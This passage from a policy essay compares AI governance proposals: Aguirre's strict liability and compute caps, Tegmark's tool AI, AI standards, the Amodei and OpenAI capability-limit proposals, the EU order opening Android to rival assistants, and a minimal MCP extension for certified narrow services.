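Aguirre's legal plan targets systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Whoever creates or operates one would face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. In some cases individuals could face criminal liability, and a judge could order a dangerous project to stop. Companies could avoid the strictest rules by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can guarantee its safety.

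The translation service would probably count as passive whatever model it ran on, so the plan leaves little need to argue about what is behind the interface. The purchasing agent probably wouldn't qualify if its planner were capable and general enough. Joint liability might then extend to the companies that supplied its parts, which would give them a reason to ask what their customers were building.

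Liability can work well for moderate losses but badly for enormous ones. Suppose an agent earns its maker $30 million a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. If victims could prove fault only a tenth of the time, the maker would expect to pay $5 million a year and would sell the agent. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $50 million a year and wouldn't sell it. But a company with only $10 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected payment would fall to $10 million a year and it would sell the agent. Aguirre accepts that liability can't ultimately prevent large-scale harm and wants a licensing system as well.

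His plan would also cap computing, initially at 10²⁷ basic arithmetic operations in total for any model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second while the model runs. Developers would have to report their figures once they reached a hundredth of either cap. NIST, and then international bodies, would set the standard for counting operations, but the count would affect what companies build only because a law limited it.

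The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a related case for tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. He argues that such tools could provide most of what people want from AGI, including medical advances. He wants governments to regulate AI somewhat like medicines, requiring companies to show that they can control a system before selling it. Controllable tools would then reach the market first and attract investment. Tegmark thinks the United States and China could each adopt such rules out of self-interest, since an AI that nobody controls would threaten both governments. So far, though, both countries have promoted standards for connecting agents.

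Peter Cihon was more hopeful about standards in *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report from the Oxford institute that also published Drexler's. He pointed out that international standards bodies had helped spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and that governments and markets can enforce standards that are officially voluntary. He worried that existing work on AI standards dealt mainly with market efficiency and ethics, and that leading AI laboratories were mostly absent from it.

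Some of what Cihon wanted has since happened. ISO has published a standard for managing AI, and the EU's AI Act gives companies a way to comply by following official European standards. The laboratories have become heavily involved in standards, and some now help run the foundation that houses MCP. But MCP, the standard they have done most to spread, mainly serves market efficiency.

### Proposals to limit risk or capability

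Existing US laws on advanced AI don't go as far as Aguirre wants. The laws in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the leaders of two AI companies proposed going further, but neither proposal is meant to replace general agents with narrow services.

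In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He instead wants laws that slow progress and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block a frontier model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. A company might also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later frontier models. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait of this kind.

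Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to demonstrate enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on their piece, concludes that this amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, since companies or governments could make the limits real by filling in the missing parts.

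Both proposals apply to models, so a frontier model could face the same tests whether it translated contracts or ran an agent. This deals with the hidden-model problem better than a protocol can, but an agent that used a less capable model might escape the new limits.

The proposals could still help narrow services indirectly. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could apparently use its newest model to build a better toxicity checker before it could use that model to develop a stronger successor. Slower progress would also give specialists longer to earn money before general models caught up. A limit based on perplexity might accidentally exempt some specialist models, such as weather models, because they don't predict text. But companies would also have more time to find uses for the general agents they already have.

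### European rules that help general assistants

At least one European interoperability rule favours general agents over narrow services. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open its Android phone system to competing AI assistants under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms. Users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The order covers 11 Android features (Sweezy, 2026, *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*), and Google has until July 2027 to make the changes (Telecompaper, *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*).

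A small company could use this access for a narrow product, such as an assistant that only reads messages aloud to blind users. But permission to act across many apps most helps assistants that can use many apps. The order therefore gives general assistants legal help that no comparable protocol for narrow services has.

Google warns that giving outside apps such deep access could cause a security catastrophe. It has an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, but an assistant that can act in a banking app could do a lot of damage. The Commission could reduce that risk by requiring signed human approval for every payment, including those that Google's own assistant makes, so that the rule doesn't favour Google. That would limit the assistants' autonomy, but they would still be general.

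### Downloadable models and other countries

Anyone with suitable hardware can download a capable model and run it in a loop privately. A voluntary certificate could still work fairly well, because buyers who cared could avoid uncertified services. This is a bigger problem for legal limits, which are supposed to cover people who don't want to comply.

Aguirre acknowledges that developers can also generally get round a local ban by moving, so he wants governments to agree on limits and use AI chips to enforce them. The chips could behave differently depending on where they were, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. But this would restrict large new training runs better than copies of models already on people's computers. Aguirre also expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

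Amodei proposes to counter competition from China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing remote access to data centres and protecting the files that contain trained models. These measures might slow a rival developer, but they wouldn't recall a model already published. A country could also apply its rules to anything sold to its own residents, as the EU did with phone chargers. That would probably work better on a large bank's suppliers than on individuals who download software from abroad.

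### The least demanding version

The least demanding version with a reasonable chance of shifting the market would be an optional MCP extension backed by a few large buyers. The extension would define common inputs and outputs for perhaps five routine tasks, such as translating documents and extracting figures from invoices. Each service would publish its test results, price, subcontractors and underlying model, and payments would need signed approval from a person. General agents could use the same services.

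Public agencies could be the first customers. An Australian Government standard for agentic AI already suggests that agencies give agents only the tools they need, set clear permissions and execution limits, and keep audit logs. It names MCP and A2A as examples of protocols that agencies might use. A government could also require staff to use a certified narrow service for routine work whenever one is good enough. The requirement would have to cover what staff use as well as what agencies buy, or it could fail as the US government's requirement to buy OSI products did.

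The effect on the whole market would probably be small. Suppose governments, hospitals and banks account for 20% of AI spending, and half of that goes on routine work. If the rule moved 40% of this routine spending from general agents to narrow services, the agents' share of the market would fall by 4 percentage points (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4). Some of the money would still go to the developers of general models, because some narrow services rent those models.

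A government could measure the effect by introducing the rule a year early in half its agencies, chosen at random. If those agencies then spent more on narrow services and less on general agents than the others did, the rule would be the likely cause. Officials should also trace how much each certified service paid for general models, since otherwise they might mistake general models with narrow interfaces for a change in what the industry builds.
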